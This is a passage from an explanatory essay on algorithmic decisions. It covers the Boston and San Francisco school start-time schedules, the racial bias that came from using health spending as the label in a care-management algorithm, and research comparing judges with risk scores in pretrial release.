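Some of the plan's defenders think a fair schedule lost to better-organised parents. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab co-signed a newspaper article criticising the changes, then met the researchers and changed his mind. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were White, although only about 15% of families in the school system were White. He suspects that families who liked their new times paid less attention. Bertsimas similarly said, according to K-12 Dive, that it is hard to see the big picture "when your kids are affected negatively".

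That may explain why the protest grew so quickly, with more than 8,000 names on a petition. But it doesn't explain why groups representing the supposed winners also opposed the plan. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other groups pointed out that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, and less likely to be able to pay for care after a school day that ended at 1:15. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, told the school committee that she already couldn't afford after-school programmes. One YMCA charged more than $700 a month to look after two children from 3:25 to 6:00. So even if early finishes had been shared equally, they would have been harder on poorer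 families.

Disruption to families seems to explain more. When Chang withdrew the plan, he wrote in a letter that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* prints the letter in full. The civil rights groups still wanted high schools to start later, but with less damage to students' jobs, activities and care of younger siblings, according to Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*.

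The survey was a poor guide to how much a changed start time would disrupt families, because it asked which times people liked. A parent who is happy with 7:30 in principle may still have arranged a job, a second child's school run and a grandmother's help around 9:30. District officials also noted that start times ranked only about the middle of parents' priorities when they chose a school, but that ranking doesn't measure how disruptive it is to have the time changed afterwards.

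Adding the missing term would have required another decision about fairness. Suppose one schedule moves a single school by 120 minutes, and another moves three schools of the same size by 40 minutes each. If the penalty is the number of minutes, it is 120 for both schedules. If the penalty is the square of the minutes, it is three times as large for the single move, at 14,400 compared with 4,800. Wu proposed that no school should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, which would rule out the 120-minute move unless the district spread it over two years.

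Any of these penalties would also have protected the old times, including their bias towards richer neighbourhoods. Goodman concludes that more stability would have meant less equity. In 1990 the city adopted a policy of rotating schools through the three start times every five years, which would have spread the bad times across schools. It never enforced the policy, and by 2017 families had had 27 years to get used to an unfair schedule.

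Goodman puts most of the blame on the public process. The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but it mostly asked them about general aims. It didn't explain clearly how the times at particular schools would change, gave families no chance to try out the program, and had no procedure for appeals. Parents who saw the schedule in December had nine months to rearrange their lives. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that few parents had understood that later start times for high schools would mean earlier ones for elementary schools. The newspaper published a simulation that let readers vary the trade-offs, but only months after the plan was dropped.

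Goodman concedes that the change might have been unacceptable however well officials explained it. A better process would probably have helped most by revealing early on the drawback that the plan had left out, while the weights were still easy to change. Most people agreed with the district's aims when asked, but objected once they saw the schedule, which is how Rittel and Webber would expect people to find out what they want from a plan. Bertsimas and colleagues hoped that algorithms would let leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community", but people in Boston had agreed only on the aims, not on what they would give up to achieve them.

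### Thousands of good plans in San Francisco

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help. A new state law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00, and the district's 133 schools had as many as 18 start times. According to UVA Darden's *optimization for school schedules*, an account from Delarue's business school, he and his colleagues Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin departed from the Boston approach by looking for many good-enough schedules rather than the best one. A schedule was good enough if it would not badly overrun the bus budget.

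The approach is called interactive optimisation. Officials state some requirements, the program returns good schedules that meet them, and the officials revise the requirements after seeing the results. For example, a transport manager might begin by asking for the lowest cost, then see that the resulting schedule gives neighbouring elementary schools very different finishing times. The manager may not have known until then that this mattered, and can add a rule to keep those times close.

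This works only if the answers come back quickly. The researchers used a much simpler approximation of bus costs, which cut the time for one schedule from about 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules and put them in a Google spreadsheet, where officials ticked boxes to add constraints. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release on the study, officials could see how each choice affected transport costs, community preferences and the disruption of existing routines, which other goals had outweighed in Boston.

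A Pareto front would also have given the officials a range of options, but only for aims that someone had already written down. The spreadsheet let them add an aim halfway through. Delarue, Lian and Martin's *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* supports this approach with a simple mathematical model of two teams, in which only the policymakers know what the city needs and only the researchers can compute schedules. If every new idea has to pass through both teams, each spends much of its time waiting for the other. The model implies that reducing this dependence helps more than making either team faster, so a district should generally invest in a better tool before a better algorithm.

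By April 2021 the district had chosen a schedule in which every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many nearby elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. The new times took effect that autumn, a year before the law required them, and the district saved more than $5 million a year on buses.

Researchers now want people to explore schedules through conversation instead of a spreadsheet. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) designs and evaluates language models for this purpose, using a small version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools and 5,857 students. With three possible start times for each school, there are only 59,049 schedules, which a computer can check easily. It is harder to interpret a request from a parent who wants one child to start no earlier than 8:30 and as little change as possible for everyone else.

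### How satisfied San Francisco's families were

A 2022 survey found that a majority of elementary school families and staff approved of the changes. In *Surprise?*, a student poster on the survey, Patel (2023) calculated an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Parents whose school got their first choice of time averaged 4.09. The average was 2.73 for those who got their second choice and 1.84, below "somewhat unsatisfied", for those who got their third.

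So most of the difference in satisfaction depended on which start time a family got, and a good process did not make people like a start time that was bad for them. Average satisfaction was 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among White respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents. Satisfaction also fell by about 0.03 points for every minute a school moved later, or nearly a full point for half an hour.

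Patel counted 6,304 responses, while the researchers describe a survey of about 27,000 people. If the larger number is everyone the district contacted, fewer than a quarter answered. Respondents tended to be slightly less satisfied at schools where more people answered, so the true average satisfaction may be lower than the survey found. However, reweighting the answers to match the district's pupils barely changed the average.

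### What two cities can prove

Interactive optimisation was only one of the differences that may explain why San Francisco's new schedule lasted and Boston's did not. California law prevented San Francisco from keeping its old high school times, whereas protesters in Boston could keep the old times by stopping the plan. San Francisco's schools were teaching online when officials made the decision, so many families had already lost their usual routines. San Francisco's earliest start was 7:50, 35 minutes later than Boston's. The researchers had also learned from their first attempt, and would probably have done some things better whatever software they used.

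The evidence on families' opinions is also hard to compare. Boston's parents reacted to a plan in the week they learned of it, while San Francisco's answered a survey after living with new start times for about a year. Some of Boston's angriest parents might have got used to the change, and some San Francisco parents might have protested if asked on the first day.

It is also unclear how much the San Francisco tool did for parents. *Let's Have a Conversation* lists them among the people who explored schedules with it, but UVA Darden describes a tool for policymakers. If officials did most of the exploring, families had to rely on them to notice the harm a schedule would do. Other districts have changed their start times without such a tool. Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later* treats Boston as a cautionary tale but reports that districts continue to make similar changes and keep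 them.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion about how officials work. In San Francisco, people who could not program settled start times for 133 schools within about four months, while still revising their aims. Boston's officials had a more exact model of their buses and more than a year of consultation, but they learned from a room full of parents what their objective had left out.

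## Health spending as a measure of who is ill

Patients whom a health system passes over for extra care seldom know that software has scored them, whereas parents in Boston could look up a new start time and object to it. Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used algorithms and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

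### Why cost seemed a sound label

A care management programme aims to help the patients who would gain most from it. Health systems have no record of how much each patient would gain, so they assume that those with the greatest needs would gain most. They have no direct record of need either, so the developer used each patient's total medical spending in the following year as the label. The model predicted this spending from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race.

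This was a reasonable choice because sick people generally get more treatment, insurers record every payment, and health systems hoped the programmes would save money. It was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used programs, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

Health spending can be a misleading measure of illness because it depends on how much care people get as well as how much they need. Suppose two patients each have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and depression. The first lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave. She sees her specialists every few months and picks up all her prescriptions, and her care costs her insurer $16,000 a year. The second works shifts and lives two bus rides from the clinic. He misses appointments and lets prescriptions lapse, and his care costs $7,000 a year, mostly for one emergency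 room visit.

If nothing changes, a model that predicts spending of $16,000 for the first patient and $7,000 for the second next year will be exactly right. A programme that accepts everyone above $12,000 would then assign a nurse to the first patient but not the second, although they have the same illnesses and the second patient's are probably under worse control.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

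Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all of whom had insurance. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients whose score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed a similar gap. The difference in blood sugar between Black and White patients with equal scores implied a 30% difference in death rates, based on estimates from earlier research.

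Lower spending on Black patients explains the gap. They cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the lower spending, including transport problems, inflexible jobs, and distrust between patients and doctors. In a trial in Oakland, Black patients took up significantly more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

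Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many patients the gap affected. They replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to swap were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. News reports often repeated the second figure, but it isn't a prediction of what a better program would select, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have and swapped patients in only one direction.

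### Why accuracy tests missed it

The model predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. An analyst who checked whether patients with equal scores had equal costs would have approved the program.

Simpler comparisons by race would not have revealed the shortfall either. Black patients in the study cost more than White patients on average ($8,442 compared with $7,540) because they were sicker, and their average score was slightly higher too. The shortfall appears only when an analyst compares equally ill people, which requires health records as well as cost records.

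Leaving out race didn't help, because a patient's past costs and procedures already reflect their access to care. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped either, since even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked the patient with paid sick leave above the one who works shifts.

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) contrast this with the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. The device measures the right quantity but is less accurate for Black patients, so comparing its readings with true oxygen levels in each group reveals the error. No such test can reveal that the label itself is wrong, as with the housing department's inspection records. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) therefore describe this kind of bias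 as harder to detect than others.

Spending was a distorted measure of need before anyone used it to make decisions, and nobody had to game the scores, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain the failure. The hospital could have found the distortion in its own records at any time, but only by asking whether it wanted to predict cost.

### The same data with a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same method and left out race, but had different labels. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest, among patients it had not trained on.

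| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its label measured. But changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group the model selected, while the group's share of avoidable costs hardly fell. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost almost nothing by predicting illness, and would have done better still by predicting avoidable cost. These figures are a better guide than the 46.5% to what a working program could achieve, because the models had to predict illness in advance.

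The hospital's doctors could have corrected the scores, since they saw details from each patient's records and had a say in who enrolled, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the study found no statistically reliable difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%.

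The enrolled patients were also no sicker than a random draw. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% for the random draw and 6.4% for the patients with the worst predicted health at each score. This doesn't prove that the doctors chose badly, because eligibility rules excluded some people, such as nursing home residents, and doctors may have favoured patients they expected to take part. But the doctors' review of the scores didn't make up for the wrong label.

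### What medical records measure

Health data contain other suspect measures besides cost. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) argues that medical data measure both the inputs and the outcomes of a model imperfectly, so a model can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them. A diabetes diagnosis appears in a record only if the patient visits a doctor, the doctor orders a test, and someone enters the right code. The record therefore shows who got tested and treated, which only partly matches who is ill.

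*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives the example of a stroke risk model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, who are presumably also more likely to have a minor stroke diagnosed. A hospital that used this model might direct stroke prevention towards people who already see doctors often.

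*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar problem with a model that used age, race and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Some people with diabetes have no diagnosis, so the model underestimated the risk of having the disease for every group, and its error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

### How to check a label

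In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend that an organisation first write down what it would ideally predict, then find out what its model actually predicts. This can take some persistence, since the staff who use a "risk score" may not know what the risk is of. If the two differ, analysts can test whether the difference matters:

1. Sort patients into bands by score.
2. Within each band, calculate the average of some measure of the goal, such as the number of chronic conditions, separately for each group of patients.
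3. Repeat this with other measures, such as blood pressure, kidney function and blood sugar.

If several health measures show that one group is sicker than another at the same score, the label is probably the problem. Analysts can then retrain the model on one of those measures and repeat the test.

The right measure depends on the decision. The playbook describes an emergency department that sorted arriving patients partly by how many resources a nurse expected them to use. The hospital suspected a problem because resource use varies with race and insurance. It asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, and analysts looked for these in the records. The existing system was much better at catching them in White patients than in Black patients. The analysts also gave more weight to missed emergencies than to false alarms, because a quick first assessment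 uses few resources. In a care management programme, a false alarm does more harm because it takes a place that someone else needs.

Every replacement label is also a proxy. A chronic condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and nurses can measure blood pressure only in patients who turn up. Obermeyer and colleagues concede this, but argue that these measures are much less biased than cost and that using several reduces the risk that the faults of any one will skew the results.

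The reply is enough to justify replacing cost as the measure of illness. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health at a given score is even larger than the study found, so the objection strengthens the case against cost. The reply gives less reason to trust the replacement, because diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings all require a visit and can agree with one another while leaving out the same people.

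One of the playbook's partner organisations wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetic patients with high blood sugar, including those who hadn't been tested. The usual approach treats anyone without a test result as if their blood sugar were low. The partner instead trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, then used it to estimate blood sugar for everyone else. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest estimates. Early results suggested that these patients were disproportionately people of colour and people from lower-income neighbourhoods.

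The kits are essential to this method because a model trained on tested patients may be wrong about untested ones. Courts face a harder version of this problem because they cannot test what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### The developer's response

Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, developed the program. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted Optum, the company repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers worked unpaid with Optum on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

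That improvement is large, but the researchers measured it in chronic conditions, which are probably close to what the new label added. The fall in bias would be more convincing if it also appeared in blood pressure and blood sugar. The result also comes from a test of a revised formula, and that test doesn't show how many hospitals later used one.

In public the company was more defensive. In October 2019, New York State's financial regulator and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to either show that the program did not discriminate or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes UnitedHealth's statement, which thanked the researchers for validating that its model was "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well,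 which nobody had disputed. Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### Later work on choosing labels

Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey, so the problem was not limited to one company's program. They reduced the bias with simple statistical adjustments, without changing the label.

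Sometimes an agency can train a model only on a proxy for the outcome it cares about. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) examines this problem in the health-cost case. It compares simple and complex models trained to predict cost, and tests how well they identify people who will have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It finds that leaving out some predictors can make the scores both more accurate about illness and fairer.

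Suppose people who live far from a hospital get less treatment. Adding distance to the model improves its predictions of cost, because remote patients do cost less, but it also moves them down the list for extra care. It is hard to know which predictors to drop for this reason. The study was able to check its answer against health records, but an agency that has such records could usually train the model on them instead of on cost.

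A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tests AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels using a small sample. The researchers used it to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions in records from 1,024 patients, and report that it could identify the least biased of the three. This would help a hospital that can't afford a large study. But earlier research had already shown which label was worst, and someone still has to think of the alternatives before a tool can compare them.

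### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness would leave in place the original assumption that the sickest people gain most from extra care. Suppose one patient has a 40% chance of an emergency admission, which a nurse could reduce to 38%, and another has a 25% chance, which a nurse could reduce to 15%. A model that ranks people by risk would put the first patient ahead, even though the second would benefit five times as much.

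Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes this point about students at risk of dropping out of college. One may be struggling with the work while another plans to leave and start a company, and tutoring would help only the first. He recommends that agencies predict the effect of helping a person rather than that person's outcome without help.

Obermeyer and colleagues say that care management programmes are widely considered effective but don't reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly aim to prevent emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The study examined who got selected, so it can't show whether better selection would make anyone healthier. That would require evidence about what the programmes do.

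Comparing patients before and after they enrol would overstate the programme's benefit, because people who have just had an unusually bad year often have a better one next, even without a nurse. A hospital with more eligible patients than places could instead choose among them by lottery and compare those who got a place with those who didn't. A successful programme also complicates later training, because patients whom nurses keep out of hospital have low costs, and the next model may rate similar people as not needing a nurse. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which classifies the ways a label can differ from the outcome people care about, lists such intervention effects among the known problems.

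Narayanan also questions whether the number of places should be fixed. Data and models cost money that could pay for more places, and he cites research showing that wider access can sometimes do more good than better targeting. Suppose a programme has 300 places and 60% of them go to people who benefit. A better model that raises this to 70% would help 30 more people. Spending the same money on 60 extra places would help 36 more, if the old model filled them equally well.

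## Pretrial release decisions by judges and by algorithms

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge can release defendants on a promise to return, ask for money as security, or keep them in jail. The choice depends largely on whether the judge expects the defendant to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, and many courts now give judges a risk score to help them predict this. Judges make millions of these decisions a year, and courts soon learn what the released defendants did. Bail is therefore an unusually good test of whether predictions from data are better than human judgement on a social problem.

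### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists compared expert judgment with formulas long before courts had computers. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same outcome, such as whether a student would do well or a parolee would reoffend. The experts considered the facts and formed an opinion, while the formulas combined facts by a fixed rule that a clerk could apply. In nearly all the studies, the formula predicted at least as well as the experts.

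Later reviews covered more evidence and found much the same result. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, formulas and experts were about equally accurate in 64, and experts were clearly more accurate in eight. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) estimated the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

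Formulas and experts tied in almost half the studies, so the formulas' advantage was modest, though a formula usually costs much less than an expert. Experts still have an important role, because a formula can use an interviewer's rating of a patient as an input, and people seem to be better at noticing things than at combining them.

These contests worked because both sides predicted an outcome that anyone could check afterwards, such as a student's grades. That was not true of the contest between planners and a program in Beijing.

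The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas which give every fact the same weight often predict better than experts, and nearly as well as formulas with fitted weights. Suppose a court wants to predict missed court dates from three facts: earlier missed dates, pending charges and youth. Software fitted to 200 past cases might give them weights of 3.1, 0.4 and 1.7. Fitted to the next 200, it might give 1.9, 1.5 and 0.8, because the results in each set of cases depend partly on chance. A rule that gives one point for each fact avoids this variation and still ranks a defendant with all three above a defendant with one. It also gives the same score whenever the facts are the same, while a judge's decision may change with fatigue.

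Courts use formulas that are nearly this crude. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that most risk scores in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment, a common American score, appear to have fitted weights to nine facts and then rounded them to make scoring easier. *Psychological AI* recommends rounding to improve predictions of missed court dates. It also reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 undisclosed variables, predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

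That comparison suggests that predictive accuracy levels off at a fairly low level, whoever or whatever makes the prediction. One way to measure accuracy is to pair defendants who failed with defendants who didn't, and count how often the tool gave the one who failed a higher score. A coin toss would get this right 50% of the time. In a review of six pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, the figure ranged from 64% to 73%.

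### When to trust a judge's intuition

Meehl's findings annoyed people who had watched experts do remarkable things. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, tried to settle the dispute together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Good poker players can develop sound intuitions even though luck decides many hands, because some moves reliably improve their chances and they soon see the results.

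Bail judges get plenty of practice but poor feedback. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned to court, and a judge who releases one may not hear what happened if a colleague takes the next hearing. Judges also react to a defendant's manner, which may be a poor predictor of risk. But they can see things that no database records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo. Whether this extra information outweighs the extra noise is an empirical question.

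### Half a million bail decisions in New York

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They studied about 555,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released later missed a court date.

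The label was whether a released defendant missed a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk when they set bail. The researchers trained a program on the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record, leaving out race and gender. The program used a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. The researchers tested it on cases that were not used in training.

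The judges' decisions matched the predicted risks rather poorly. They released nearly half of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of these released defendants missed a court date. They also jailed many people with low predicted risk.

The researchers simulated what would happen if courts instead released people in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. For every 100 defendants, the results were roughly these:

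| | Jailed | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 26 | 11.3 |
| Program, jailing as many people | 26 | 8.5 |
| Program, allowing as many missed dates | 15 | 11.3 |

The second row shows a 24.7% fall in missed court dates, and the third shows a 41.9% fall in jailing. The study uses "crime" as shorthand for missed court dates, so news reports that the program could cut crime by a quarter were misleading.

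Some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency. When the researchers trained a second program to imitate the judges, it made better decisions than they did. It had learned their general practice without the variation from case to case. Dawes's crude formulas have much the same advantage.

### Outcomes for people in jail

The simulation is difficult because a court can observe whether defendants return only if a judge releases them. The labels therefore exist only for a group that judges selected, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

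Suppose two men have the same age, charge and record, but one threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge jails him and releases the other, who returns to court on time. A program trained on the released man learns that people with this record are safe, and the simulation counts both releases as successes. Collecting more cases wouldn't help, because judges would keep jailing the men who make threats.

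Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using differences between judges. Within a courthouse, chance largely determined which judge a defendant saw, so lenient and strict judges saw similar groups of defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all known, and had the program select the riskiest of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's.

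Suppose that out of 100 defendants, lenient judges release 85, of whom 14 miss a court date, while strict judges release 75, of whom 11 miss one. The strict judges have jailed ten more people and prevented three missed dates. The program instead picks ten people to jail from the lenient judges' 85. If seven of those ten missed a date, it has prevented seven missed dates with the same number of extra detentions. This comparison doesn't require guessing any outcomes, because the program only picks from people the lenient judges released, and the court recorded whether each of them missed a date.

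In the real data, the program did considerably better than the strict judges in this test. The test can show that the program would make better choices about whom to jail, but not what would happen if it freed people whom even lenient judges had jailed. The figures in the table depend on those missing outcomes, so the researchers estimated them from released people with similar records, then checked how the gains changed if the jailed defendants were actually riskier. The gains shrank as the assumed difference in risk grew, but they didn't disappear quickly. So there is good evidence that the program ranks defendants better than judges do, but the exact size of the gain is less certain.

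### Other things a judge may care about

A program can also appear to beat judges because it is built for a simpler goal. Suppose a judge releases a mother of two who has a 30% chance of missing court, and jails a man with a 20% chance who has threatened his former partner. If only missed court dates count, the judge made a mistake, and the program would have released the man first. But the judge may have been thinking about the children and the former partner, and may have made the right decision.

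Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem omitted payoff bias. It arises when researchers score decision-makers on one outcome, but the decision-makers also care about others. An algorithm may then look better than a judge even if it makes decisions that the judge, and most other people, would consider worse.

The researchers tested for it by checking the outcomes judges most likely had in mind. If judges were accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence, a program that ignored violence should have allowed more of it. Instead, the simulated releases also led to fewer arrests for new crimes, including violent ones. To check whether judges might have been protecting racial fairness, the researchers required the program to release defendants of every racial group at the same rate. It still reduced missed court dates by about 23%.

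These tests rule out the most plausible justifications for the judges' decisions, but not aims that nobody records, such as keeping a parent at home or a patient in treatment. This limitation seems acceptable for bail, because the law gave judges a short list of aims and the researchers could check a longer list. The same method would be of little use for a neighbourhood plan, where unrecorded aims may be most of what people want.

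### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A program that predicts better than judges may not improve their decisions, since they can ignore it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, does improve them. The assessment rates each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of committing a new crime, and it flags a risk of violence. A formula turns these results into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases and made the final decision in all of them.

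In this county the main choice is between cash bail and a "signature bond", a promise to return without a deposit. Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, since some people pay it, and some people with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants to hold them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests. The table shows how the decisions compared with the recommendations, per 100 cases:

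| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8 | 18.2 |

The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. But the rate of cash bail barely changed, at about 25% without the score and 26% with it, and the judge's decisions did not become measurably more accurate.

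Selective labels complicate this comparison too, because nobody knows how people with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves the problem by ensuring that both halves contain about the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge gives a signature bond to 60 such people per 100 cases without the score and 62 with it, then using the score spared two people per 100 cases from needless cash bail. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many people had needless cash bail in total.

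*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the first analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect. It found some signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards high-risk men, but no substantial change in racial differences.

#### The score without the judge

The score alone didn't decide any case in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The table shows roughly why. The court knows how defendants behaved in the 20.7 cases where the judge gave a signature bond and the score recommended cash bail. But in the 9.4 cases where the judge required cash, it doesn't know how defendants would have behaved on the signature bond the score recommended.

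About a quarter of the people in the study were arrested for a new crime. If the same was true of the 20.7, about 15.5 of them were not arrested again, and the score would have given them all needless cash bail. In the best case for the score, none of the 9.4 whose outcomes are unknown would have been arrested again either, and it would have spared them all needless bail. Even then, it would have imposed about six more needless bails per 100 cases than the judge did. Its effect on new arrests could range from five fewer to four more.

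The full analysis uses more information but reaches a similar result. Following the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, and the difference in new arrests was too uncertain to show which did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for types of case in which a judge should follow the recommendation. The only ones they found had the violence flag and fairly high scores on both other risks, and the improvement in those cases was tiny.

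The study repeated the comparison with Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 received only the facts used to calculate the score, so today's far more capable models would have had no more information to work with. The instructions, printed in the 2024 version of the study, told the model to require cash bail if the risks were "too high" and to avoid it if the risk of unnecessary jailing was "too high". They did not define "too high", so the model had to decide what counted as too high, which was the hardest part of the question.

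#### Why the two studies disagree

The program easily beat the judges in New York, while the score in Wisconsin did no better than the judge and probably did worse. This is perhaps partly because the New York program learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment is a short national checklist. However, evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods is mixed, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, because the usual facts about a defendant are few and simple.

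A more important difference is that Kleinberg and colleagues compared the program with judges at the same jailing rate, so it could outperform them only by choosing better whom to jail. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail in about 36 of every 100 cases, while the judge required it in 25. Much of the excess needless bail therefore came from the cutoff officials had set, and a score can rank people well even if its cutoff is bad. The trial tested the whole recommendation as a court would use it, which is more realistic but reveals less about how well the score ranks people.

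The trial results are also interim, covering about 40% of the enrolled cases in one county. But the small effect on the judge is typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the studies they reviewed that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. A court that buys a score because of the New York simulation shouldn't expect anything like a 42% fall in jailing.

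### How many needless detentions is one failure worth?

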